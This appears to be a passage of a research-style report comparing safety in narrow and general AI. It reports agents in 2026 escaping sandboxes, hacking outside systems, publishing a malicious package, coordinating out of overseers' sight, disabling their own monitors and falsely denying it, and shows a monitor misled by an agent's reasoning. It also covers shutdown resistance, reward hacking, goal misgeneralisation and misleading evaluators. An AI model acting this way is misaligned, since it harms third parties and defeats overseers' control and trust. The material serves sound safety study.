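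This conclusion depends on how likely the attempt to disable the mechanism is to work. Suppose it works with probability q, and the operators end the task if they catch the agent trying. The agent's chance of succeeding at the task is then 90% × q, which is more than 72% only if q is above 80%. Good monitoring can therefore remove the incentive, even for an agent that cares only about success, but only while the agent is likely enough to be caught.

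Whether an agent resists a stop order also depends on how it chooses its actions. An agent trained to accept such orders as part of its task has no reason to treat them as obstacles. The argument that agents will resist is most worrying for those whose training rewards success and little else.

Chess engines do something similar inside the game. They collect material and guard their king because both help with almost any plan, but a piece such as a queen has no use outside the game.

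One argument for concentrating on narrow AI is that AlphaFold doesn't need a general model of the world that includes itself, so it can't form the aim of staying switched on or gaining power. On this view, such aims are a side effect of general intelligence. The argument allows for exceptions, such as a specialised military system that someone trains to protect itself, or a group of narrow systems that together behave like a general one.

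This is convincing about AlphaFold, but a system can learn to avoid being stopped without any model of itself. Suppose a company trains a trading program by trial and error, rewards it for each day's profit and halts it for the day whenever it loses 5%. If the program usually makes money, it will tend to learn to trade cautiously as its losses approach 5%, because a halted program earns nothing more that day. It can learn this from patterns in the numbers alone. AlphaFold had no similar opportunity, because its training scored predictions against measured structures and no prediction affected whether the program would keep running.

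Some narrow systems plan, which counts against another possible explanation, that they are harmless because they only match patterns. Stockfish and AlphaZero search through future moves, but engineers wrote that search procedure. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a network can learn to look ahead on its own, using the network inside Leela, the open chess engine, without its search procedure.

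The team changed the network's internal signals for one square of the board at a time and recorded how much its choice of move changed. In some positions, the effect was unusually large for a square that the player would move to only after the opponent's reply. The team also trained a simple program to read the network's internal signals, and this program could predict that later move with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela identified a single best line of play.

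So a narrow network can learn to plan ahead, at least for a few moves in sharp positions, which means a lack of planning can't explain why it is harmless. Its plans involve only pieces and squares. The experiments did not look for aims outside chess, but the network receives no information about anything outside the game, and its training never rewarded it for affecting anything else.

### What agents did in 2026

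The instrumental argument was largely theoretical until developers began to report agents breaking into real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking cybersecurity tests escaped their *sandboxes*, the isolated computers meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents working on separate tasks left messages for one another in a shared software store, although the developers had not allowed them to communicate. The agents exchanged passwords and attack methods, and eventually divided up the work.

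OpenAI concluded that attempts to cheat on the test were a main cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Some agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores.

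Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and gaining access that might be useful to the group. This is close to what the instrumental argument predicts. Other agents refused to take part once they saw what was happening, so being capable didn't automatically lead to this behaviour.

In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It covers four cases in which Claude models, each working alone, broke into other organisations' systems. All four happened during tests in which a model had to find a hidden flag. Each model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the people who set up the tests had mistakenly left it connected to the real internet.

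Claude Mythos 5 caused the most serious case. It needed an email account to publish a malicious package, so it looked for money to pay for a phone number to use for the account. It later uploaded the package to PyPI, the public store from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used passwords leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It took each of these steps in order to find the flag.

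Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model broke into an outside system and stopped when it realised the system was real. When Anthropic reran that moment, the model usually continued, so its decision to stop may have been lucky. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

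Anthropic at first thought the models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It changed its mind after an experiment on Mythos 5, in which researchers restarted the model partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier part of the task, were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system.

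Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued the task recklessly and reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that would have required them to stop. It found no aims beyond the task and no attempt to evade oversight. It could not find a single root cause, but one likely contributor was a decision to leave some exercises out of Mythos 5's training. In those exercises, the task was impossible and the model earned its reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic now calls the decision to omit them a mistake.

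Cases this serious are rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no others of similar severity, although only 9.2 million of those records showed possible signs of internet access.

The incidents OpenAI disclosed in October happened during routine programming. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system when it switched off automatic alerts to the security team. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agent had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's chat history, and it took this as a reason to suppress the alerts. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed the monitor from a program it was moving, to match an example it was copying. That agent, which The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own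 safety monitors* (2026) identifies as GPT-6 Astra, then falsely told the programmer that it had not removed the monitor.

Both agents had considered whether to keep the monitoring in place. OpenAI suggested that they might have been too persistent in following instructions, but it had not ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring and said it had no "satisfying explanation". Persistence could explain why an agent would remove a monitor to match an example, but it explains the false denial less well. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not count these incidents among its most severe, and that nobody outside the company was harmed.

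METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by an organisation that tests AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. The catalogue shows that OpenAI's false denial was not an isolated case, though a list of known cases can't establish how common the behaviour is.

These events fit the instrumental argument only in part. They are much better evidence of reckless short-term resource-seeking than of a lasting desire for power. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how the company had paused access to a model built for very long tasks after it failed in ways that had not shown up in tests before deployment. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, traces the behaviour to the model's training,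 which had taught it to keep working for long periods without giving up. In the break-ins, agents did seek access and passwords to achieve other goals. But Anthropic's models never tried to keep themselves running after their task, and the October agents' motives are unknown.

### The case for ordinary controls

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can control general-purpose AI by much the same means as other technologies. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, likewise holds that the danger comes from how people deploy a system and what they connect it to.

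Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, meaning what a system can do, from power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They expect capability to keep growing, but think it leads to a loss of control only if people let the system turn it into power. Many safety researchers assume that very capable systems will gain power whatever people do, so they try to ensure those systems have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop systems from gaining that power. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many limits on a system's power lie outside it, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design.

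They also think people debate too narrow a choice of controls. Engineers already use many methods that fall between the extremes of trusting the model's own judgment and having a person approve every action. A company can give an agent only the permissions its task requires, a rule that security engineers call *least privilege*. The company can also make actions reversible, watch for unusual behaviour and stop the system automatically when a measurement passes a safe limit. Simpler and more reliable programs can supervise more capable ones.

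Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further evidence could show that the true risk is zero, just as measuring an asteroid's path more exactly can show whether it will hit the Earth. They doubt that a company would ever give great power to a system that takes instructions too literally. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. If a system only pretends to be safe, developers can inspect its internals and use other AI systems to help detect this. Companies also have commercial reasons to do so, since a badly controlled agent makes too many errors to be worth using.

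Their confidence depends partly on a prediction that AI systems will not become much more capable than people with their own AI tools. This prediction matters more to their case than any single control does. If it is wrong, a system might get around controls in ways its operators can't anticipate.

Much of the evidence from 2026 supports them. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. As is standard in such tests, it had also switched off its products' usual cybersecurity safeguards, which would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. OpenAI found that the instructions and supporting software in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100. Its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents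 entered Hugging Face.

OpenAI had also missed a warning. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know about the messages. Organisations have failed in this way with many older technologies.

Security specialists drew similar lessons. In *Fragments*, the programmer Fowler (2026) compared the break-ins to a virus escaping from a laboratory and blamed the developers' weak controls. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, McKerchar argued that the incidents were containment failures and that long-established security practices still determine the result.

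Other evidence is harder to reconcile with the deployment view. Narayanan and Kapoor expect early tests to expose a reckless system before it can do much damage, but in these cases the damage happened during testing. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed that Mythos 5 would behave this badly. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out by combining security flaws that nobody had known about. A program that spends days looking for a way out may escape a sandbox that contains ordinary software.

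Monitoring can also fail because the agent's own words mislead the monitor. Anthropic tested a system that reads records of its models' work afterwards, including their written reasoning. The system flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, the system flagged about half. Developers can fix this weakness only if they treat the agent's explanation of its behaviour as possibly wrong.

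The most direct evidence that the model itself matters comes from experiments that kept the setting constant. Anthropic gave eight models the same simulated programming tasks and counted how often each tried to get past its sandbox boundary.

| Model | Runs with an escape attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% |
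| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0% |

All eight had the same reach, so the differences must come largely from the models and their training. Some of the improvement might disappear outside a simulation, since newer models may be better at recognising a test. Narayanan and Kapoor titled a 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. Anthropic's comparison supports the reply, while OpenAI's hundredfold reduction shows how much the surrounding system can contribute.

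Restricting permissions interferes more with an agent's work than with a narrow system's. AlphaFold predicts structures just as well without an internet connection or permission to change files. A coding agent needs that access to do its work, and the agents in the October cases weakened monitoring using access they had been given for their jobs. Their operators could protect the monitors by putting them on a separate system that no agent can edit, but the agents would still need permission to change the rest of the company's code.

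## Have safety findings and methods from narrow systems held for general ones?

Years before language models could operate a computer, researchers studied safety problems in small game-playing agents and tested remedies on them. Many of these experiments date from 2016 to 2021, so researchers have had time to see which results held for general-purpose models.

### The boat that circled for points

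In the racing game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI researchers trained an agent to maximise its score, assuming that a high score would mean racing well. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared after each hit, and circled there, timing its laps to hit them as they returned. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

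DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a *shaping reward*, which guides an agent on the way to a distant goal. Shaping rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version, the designer gives each position on the course a number Φ, such as the distance covered so far, and pays the agent

Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

for each move. Going forward ten metres earns ten points and going back loses ten, so a lap that ends where it began earns nothing. In CoastRunners, each lap of the lagoon earned the value of three targets, and the agent could repeat it again and again.

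OpenAI's diagnosis was that people often reward an easily measured proxy because the real goal is hard to write down. This has held up well, as coding agents that rewrite their tests exploit the same kind of gap between proxy and goal. The mathematical fix hasn't carried over because it needs a formula for progress, and nobody has one for how close a half-written program is to what a customer wants.

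OpenAI also suggested training agents on many games, so that they would pick up a common-sense idea of what a race is for. Language models have since acquired much of this common sense from text, and they can often recognise cheating in another agent's work. But in the cybersecurity tests described earlier, some models kept cheating after written instructions forbade it. So a better understanding of what people want doesn't guarantee that an agent will act on it.

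### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) tested this in CoinRun, a game in which the agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

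This is *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent in a new setting keeps its skills but pursues a goal other than the intended one. It differs from reward hacking because the agent scores poorly on its own reward. The CoinRun agent missed its points, while the CoastRunners boat, which hacked its reward, scored very well.

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for the problem. Training must be varied enough to teach general skills, and pursuing some other goal must earn nearly the same reward during training. An agent may then learn whichever goal is easier. In another of their games, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce in training, and when the researchers made them plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect keys they didn't need.

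It is hard to predict which wrong goal an agent will learn. One of Langosco's agents had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it took the gem 89% of the time, so it was following colour more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in similar mazes and found that shape usually mattered more. Goals learned in a first stage of training also persisted through a second stage that rewarded something else. Language models are also trained in several stages, but a pattern from 8-by-8 mazes may not apply to them.

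*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes a version of CoinRun for language models. The researchers turned maths problems into multiple-choice questions with the correct answer always at option A. Models were rewarded only for correct answers, but they could get the same reward by always choosing A as by doing the maths. The researchers then tested the models with the options shuffled. One model, Llama 3.1-8B, got 31% right and chose A 94% of the time, while a version trained on shuffled options got 82% right.

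Some of the models could still do the maths. A language model judged that Qwen2.5-3B reached the correct result in its reasoning and then picked a wrong option on 66% of the questions. A simpler check, which compared the last number in the reasoning with the right answer, gave 19%. The true rate is uncertain, but by either measure the model kept some of its skill while choosing answers by a different rule.

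The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy after the same training. Llama 3.1-8B did not, though it is bigger than some of the other models that failed, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model learns the shortcut. All of these models are far smaller than the ones leading companies sell.

In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. Varied training has worked less well as a cure for affected language models. Mishra and colleagues trained such models further with shuffled answers, which restored some of them, but two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84% of the time on a small set of general-knowledge questions.

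Variety also works only for features that developers think to vary, and it is hard to vary whether a task is part of training at all. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show how severe the resulting failure could be. They first taught a small model to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions marked "A" and refuses those marked "B", and Bob does the reverse. Then they rewarded the model for correct answers to questions marked "A". Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions but fell from 40% to zero on the same questions marked "B". The training had made the model behave like Alice without removing any knowledge. The team built this fault in on purpose, so the experiment shows that such a failure is possible but not how common it is.

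Claude Mythos 5 may be the closest case in a leading model. Anthropic thinks that leaving exercises in accepting failure out of its training probably contributed to the model's attacks on real systems. If training always rewards persistence, a model can learn to persist when it should stop, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a problem in language models called *emergent misalignment*, in which extra training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, makes a model behave badly on many others. A CoinRun agent can't develop this problem because it has no behaviour outside the game.

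### Learning from human comparisons

OpenAI had also suggested using human feedback to fix faulty rewards. Within a year, Christiano, Leike and colleagues got this working on Atari games and simulated robots (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and used it to train the agent. They mainly collected choices on pairs of clips where several copies of the reward model disagreed.

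On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Results on Atari were mixed even with 5,500 comparisons, and in one game the agent never got past the first level. The best demonstration was a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define. A simulated robot learned it from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward by hand and got a less elegant flip.

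The method's main weakness appeared in the same project. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The evaluators couldn't judge depth from the picture. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make the distance visible.

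Christiano and colleagues found another fault when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. As the agent improved, it reached situations that the reward model had never seen. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The team concluded that people must keep giving feedback throughout training. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added recordings of expert play. Their agents beat human performance on two of nine games, but they too reported that agents hacked the learned reward.

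Developers later used the same approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train chatbots, with written answers in place of video clips. This is probably the most successful transfer of a safety method from narrow systems to general ones, but its weakness carried over too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on an imperfect reward taught models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. Other known faults of models trained this way include flattering users and boasting.

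The same study tried a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. The models became more correct, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, this reward did not encourage good explanations, so evaluators often said they were unsure. A developer may therefore have to choose between a model that is right more often and one whose answers people can follow.

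The fix for the robot hand didn't transfer to general systems. Adding white lines worked because the evaluators lacked only one fact, the distance to the object. Someone reading a long legal argument or a thousand lines of code may not know which fact they are missing.

### Search and imitation without a referee

Human feedback fails when a task is too hard for people to judge. Two proposed solutions borrow from DeepMind's game programs. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, improved through a loop in which its network learned to imitate the program's search and then guided a stronger search.

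Iterated amplification replaces the search with a person assisted by a model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a human who answers a question with access to a model M. Developers train M to imitate Amp(M), which gives the human a better assistant, and then repeat the process. Suppose someone wants to know whether a long contract contains a trap. They split it into clauses, ask the model about each one and combine the answers. After training, the model can assess a whole contract in one step, and the person can use it to compare a hundred contracts.

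*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes its method as closely related to the one behind AlphaGo Zero, except that it uses no external reward. In experiments, the method efficiently learned complex behaviour on algorithmic tasks, which have exact answers and split neatly into parts.

The missing reward is a serious difference. AlphaGo Zero also trained on the results of finished games, so when it misjudged a position, it tended to lose games and correct the mistake. In amplification, errors can build up. If a question is split into 64 parts and the model answers each part correctly 99% of the time, all 64 answers will be right only about 53% of the time (0.99⁶⁴). The person combining the answers may catch some mistakes, but there is no game result to reveal the rest.

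### Debate as self-play

AlphaGo Zero also learned by playing against itself. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models through self-play in debates. Two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question, taking turns to make short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Only one side can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

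In theory, debate lets a judge settle questions too large to examine directly. Suppose an argument runs for ten turns, with ten possible statements at each. There are ten billion possible debates, but the judge reads only one. If both sides argue as well as possible, that one is enough, because either side would have steered towards any line that favoured it. Irving and colleagues prove a version of this using complexity theory. In their first experiment, two agents argued over a handwritten digit by revealing single pixels to a program that had to identify the digit. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

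*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) states that the proposal assumes telling the truth is easier than lying. The paper asks whether this would hold for statements that are hard to check, and whether people could judge debaters much more persuasive than themselves.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 people and several AI models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the arguments. For comparison, some people heard from a single adviser who argued for one side.

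| Judge and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, debate with weighted group voting | 46% | 65% |
| People, single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

The gain for people is real but modest, since random guessing would give 50%. The study deliberately included many people who started with a false belief about the subject, so it mainly shows that debate can correct misconceptions. It doesn't show that people can judge well between experts on a question they have no opinion about.

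The mixed results for AI judges matter because developers would like to automate the judging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles. One copy of the strong model proposed a solution and another criticised it. This helped the judge in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism for itself, though this explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. Further rounds of argument after the first criticism added no measurable benefit.

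These studies used debate to judge answers from finished models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate in training, which is closer to the original idea. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A Google model solved hard maths problems, and a weaker model judged its solutions without seeing the correct answers. The solver improved at first, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, because it was learning to fool the judge. In the debate version, the model also trained as a critic, and the judge read its criticism before deciding. If six of the judge's eight votes favoured a solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

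Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. With debate, accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak. Without an answer key, developers can't see when a model starts to get worse, so they need a method that doesn't depend on stopping training at the right moment.

Debate also gave the critic a new way to cheat, by exploiting the judge's bias towards long answers. In early trials the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting criticism to 150 words, which also stops the critic from explaining a complicated error in full. They think a critic will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers impose a limit like this.

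Self-play's opponent that searches for mistakes carried over to general systems, but its referee that can't be persuaded did not. The rules of chess decided whether AlphaZero had lost, and no argument could change the result. Even with that kind of referee, self-play left KataGo with a blind spot that both of its sides shared, and two copies of a language model could easily share one too.

### Reading a chess network

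If people can't rely on a model's statements, they might look inside it. Chess engines are a good place to practice this. Thomas McGrath and colleagues looked for human ideas in AlphaZero's network in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). They used Stockfish to score many positions for features such as material and king safety, then trained simple programs, called probes, to predict those scores from the network's internal signals. The probes worked for many features, although AlphaZero's training included no human games. The team also tracked when each idea appeared during training.

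A probe of this kind can find only ideas that someone has already named. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for ideas that people lacked. They looked for consistent differences between the network's signals for the line of play AlphaZero chose and its signals for weaker lines. They kept those that were uncommon in human games and helped another network learn to play better. Four grandmasters then studied positions illustrating these ideas, and all four did better on new puzzles afterwards. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people can learn from the internal workings of a system that outplays them.

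Researchers also use probes on language models. The technique transfers easily, but the labels are harder to get. Stockfish can score a million chess positions for king safety, whereas no program can label a million sentences by whether a model represents them as true. Researchers who want a probe for honesty have to train it on statements that people have already checked.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that even if every training label is correct, a system could learn to predict either the truth or what a human engineer would say. This resembles the coin example, because the two predictions differ only in cases that would fool the engineer. A probe could have the same fault, which would appear in the cases where people most want to use one. In chess, researchers can also check whether a newly found idea wins games, but there is no equally simple test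 for a newly found "honesty" signal.

### Will the findings keep holding?

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argues that findings about neural networks often remain true as the networks grow, even when they gain unexpected abilities. One of his main examples is *adversarial examples*, inputs designed to make a network fail. Researchers discovered them in 2013, and Steinhardt knew of no network that was immune. The main remedy for all of them was training on the attacks, which only ever worked partly. The attacks on KataGo and on recent Claude models fit this pattern.

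Steinhardt also makes a comparison with biology. In the mid-20th century, a group of scientists studied viruses that infect bacteria, although many colleagues thought these too simple to teach much about larger organisms. Their discoveries became a foundation of genetics. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to AI research, because biologists could study humans to check which findings applied to them, while AI researchers can't yet check findings against systems that don't exist.

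Steinhardt's most important premise is that a skilled network extends what it has learned in one of a fairly small number of sensible ways. Three well-chosen yes-or-no facts are enough to identify which of eight plausible goals a model has learned. CoinRun fits this premise well, since a few randomly placed coins distinguished "get the coin" from "go right". Steinhardt accepts that "do what people want" and "fool people" may produce the same outputs, and hopes that tools for looking inside models will tell them apart. He also says that measurements wouldn't help against a deceptive system much smarter than people, so developers must avoid building one.

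In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares expects the methods to fail at some point. He argues that bad arithmetic hurts an agent whatever it wants, so many kinds of training push it towards the same accurate ways of thinking. Nothing comparable pushes it towards its developers' goals, which means an agent with excellent judgment could want almost anything.

Soares then predicts that at some point an AI system's abilities will extend far beyond its training, to whole fields such as physics and bioengineering. He calls this a "sharp left turn". Rules that developers had trained into the system, such as accepting shutdown, would then stop constraining it, because a system able to plan that well would treat them as obstacles. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection gave humans hunger and sexual desire because these led their ancestors to leave more descendants. But when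 humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms instead of trying to have as many descendants as possible.

Evolution is a single case, and developers, unlike natural selection, can inspect the internals of the systems they train and change their methods after a bad result. Soares agrees that this improves their chances, but doesn't think current plans make enough use of it.

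Whether the turn would be sharp is a separate question. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* describes research in which apparent leaps in ability disappeared when the researchers used measures that were fairer to small models. But what a system can accomplish can still change suddenly. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 0.6% of such tasks. At 99% it will finish 37%, and at 99.9% about 90%. Gradual improvement on each step can therefore take an agent from almost always failing to usually finishing the task, which is the result a safety team would care about.

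The history so far supports Steinhardt on findings more than on remedies. Small systems exploited proxies, learned wrong goals and fooled evaluators, and language models later did the same. The fixes transferred less reliably because each depended on something in the original setting, such as a position on a course or a coin that someone could move. Reward hacking, for example, appeared in CoastRunners and later in coding agents, where the fix is not as simple.

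CoinRun and its language-model version support Soares's starting point, that skill can carry over to a new setting when the goal doesn't. They give much less support to his prediction that alignment will break as abilities grow. In Anthropic's simulated programming tasks, each new Claude Opus model tried to escape less often than the one before. Soares would not be reassured, because he expects such measures to improve before alignment breaks and create a false sense of security. He admits that this makes his prediction hard to test in time. He says he could change his mind if he had a better technical understanding of intelligence, or if he saw AI pass certain thresholds of ability without alignment breaking.

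Others have argued, against Soares, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the dispute, suggests that the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of supervision. People read a chatbot's answers and can correct it constantly, but an agent that works alone for days gets few corrections, and its training may not have covered the situations it reaches. The model that OpenAI paused access to was built for very long tasks, so its conditions were closer to the ones that worry Soares.

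## Which systems can people misuse, and how do the safeguards differ?

AlphaFold will predict a structure for anyone who gives it a sequence, and it has no way of finding out why they want it.

The danger of misuse depends on how severe the worst use would be, how much expertise it takes, whether the system can recognise and refuse harmful requests, and whether the developer can withdraw the system after release. Five kinds of system compare roughly as follows.

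| System | Worst plausible misuse | Expertise needed | Can it refuse? | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game engine | Cheating | Almost none | No | No, anyone can keep a copy |
| Weather model | Choosing a day for an attack | Little | No | Only if the developer hosts it |
| Structure predictor | Modest help with harmful biology | High | No | Only if the developer hosts it |
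| Generative biological design tool | Designing a toxin, perhaps one day a pathogen | High, but falling | Very rarely | Only if the developer hosts it |
| General-purpose agent | Major cyberattacks, help with biological weapons | Low for many tasks | Yes, but unreliably | Only if the developer hosts it |

A developer hosts a system by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting users send in requests. It can then block a user or shut the system down. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't get them back.

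Stockfish does badly in three of the table's four columns because anyone can use it, it can't refuse requests, and nobody could recall all the copies. This matters little, since the worst misuse is cheating at chess. The general-purpose agent is the only system in the table that routinely refuses requests, but it also has some of the most dangerous uses. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on targets such as hospitals and water treatment plants, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell security products, so they gain from such warnings. But OpenAI also held back part of its own product. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model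 had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cybersecurity abilities.

The risk of misuse depends as much on what a system adds to the tools people already have as on what it can do. An arsonist could use GraphCast to find a hot, windy day, but an ordinary weather forecast would work just as well.

### Design tools for biology

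A generative biological design tool works in the opposite direction from a structure predictor. The user describes a property, such as attaching to a certain protein on cancer cells, and the tool proposes molecules that might have it. These tools are *dual-use*, meaning that people can use the same ability for good or harm. For example, a model that helps chemists avoid toxic drugs has to learn something about what makes a molecule toxic.

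Such a tool returns a design and stops, so it is about as unlikely as the chess engine Stockfish to escape its operators' control. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that this is little comfort, because a malicious expert needs only a model with powerful abilities in one dangerous field. The argument is sound, but the danger from current tools depends on how much they add to an expert's abilities.

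*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined whether AI tools could help people cause three kinds of biological harm. Its committee found that existing tools could design toxins, but expected the damage to stay local, since a toxin, unlike a virus, doesn't spread from person to person. The tools could model only some specific features that might make an existing pathogen more harmful, and they lacked the data to do much more. No tool could design a new virus, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so.

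The finding about new viruses is already dated, because researchers have since used AI to design a working virus from scratch, although it infects bacteria and not people. The committee had expected its conclusions to become dated, and recommended an "if-then" strategy in which the government watches for warning signs and acts when they appear. For instance, if someone collects data that clearly link viral sequences to the severity of disease, officials should test whether models can predict or design that severity. The committee treats data as the earliest warning because models come after the data they learn from, as AlphaFold came after decades of measured protein structures. Black, Webster and colleagues (2026) likewise closely link a biological model's dangerous abilities to the type of data it was trained on. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* also finds that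 data limits these models more than computing power does, which is a problem for laws that select models by the computing power used to train them.

A design on a computer can't harm anyone until someone makes the molecule or organism and gets it to work. The National Academies found that AI tools don't necessarily make this easier. Automated laboratories may eventually make it easier.

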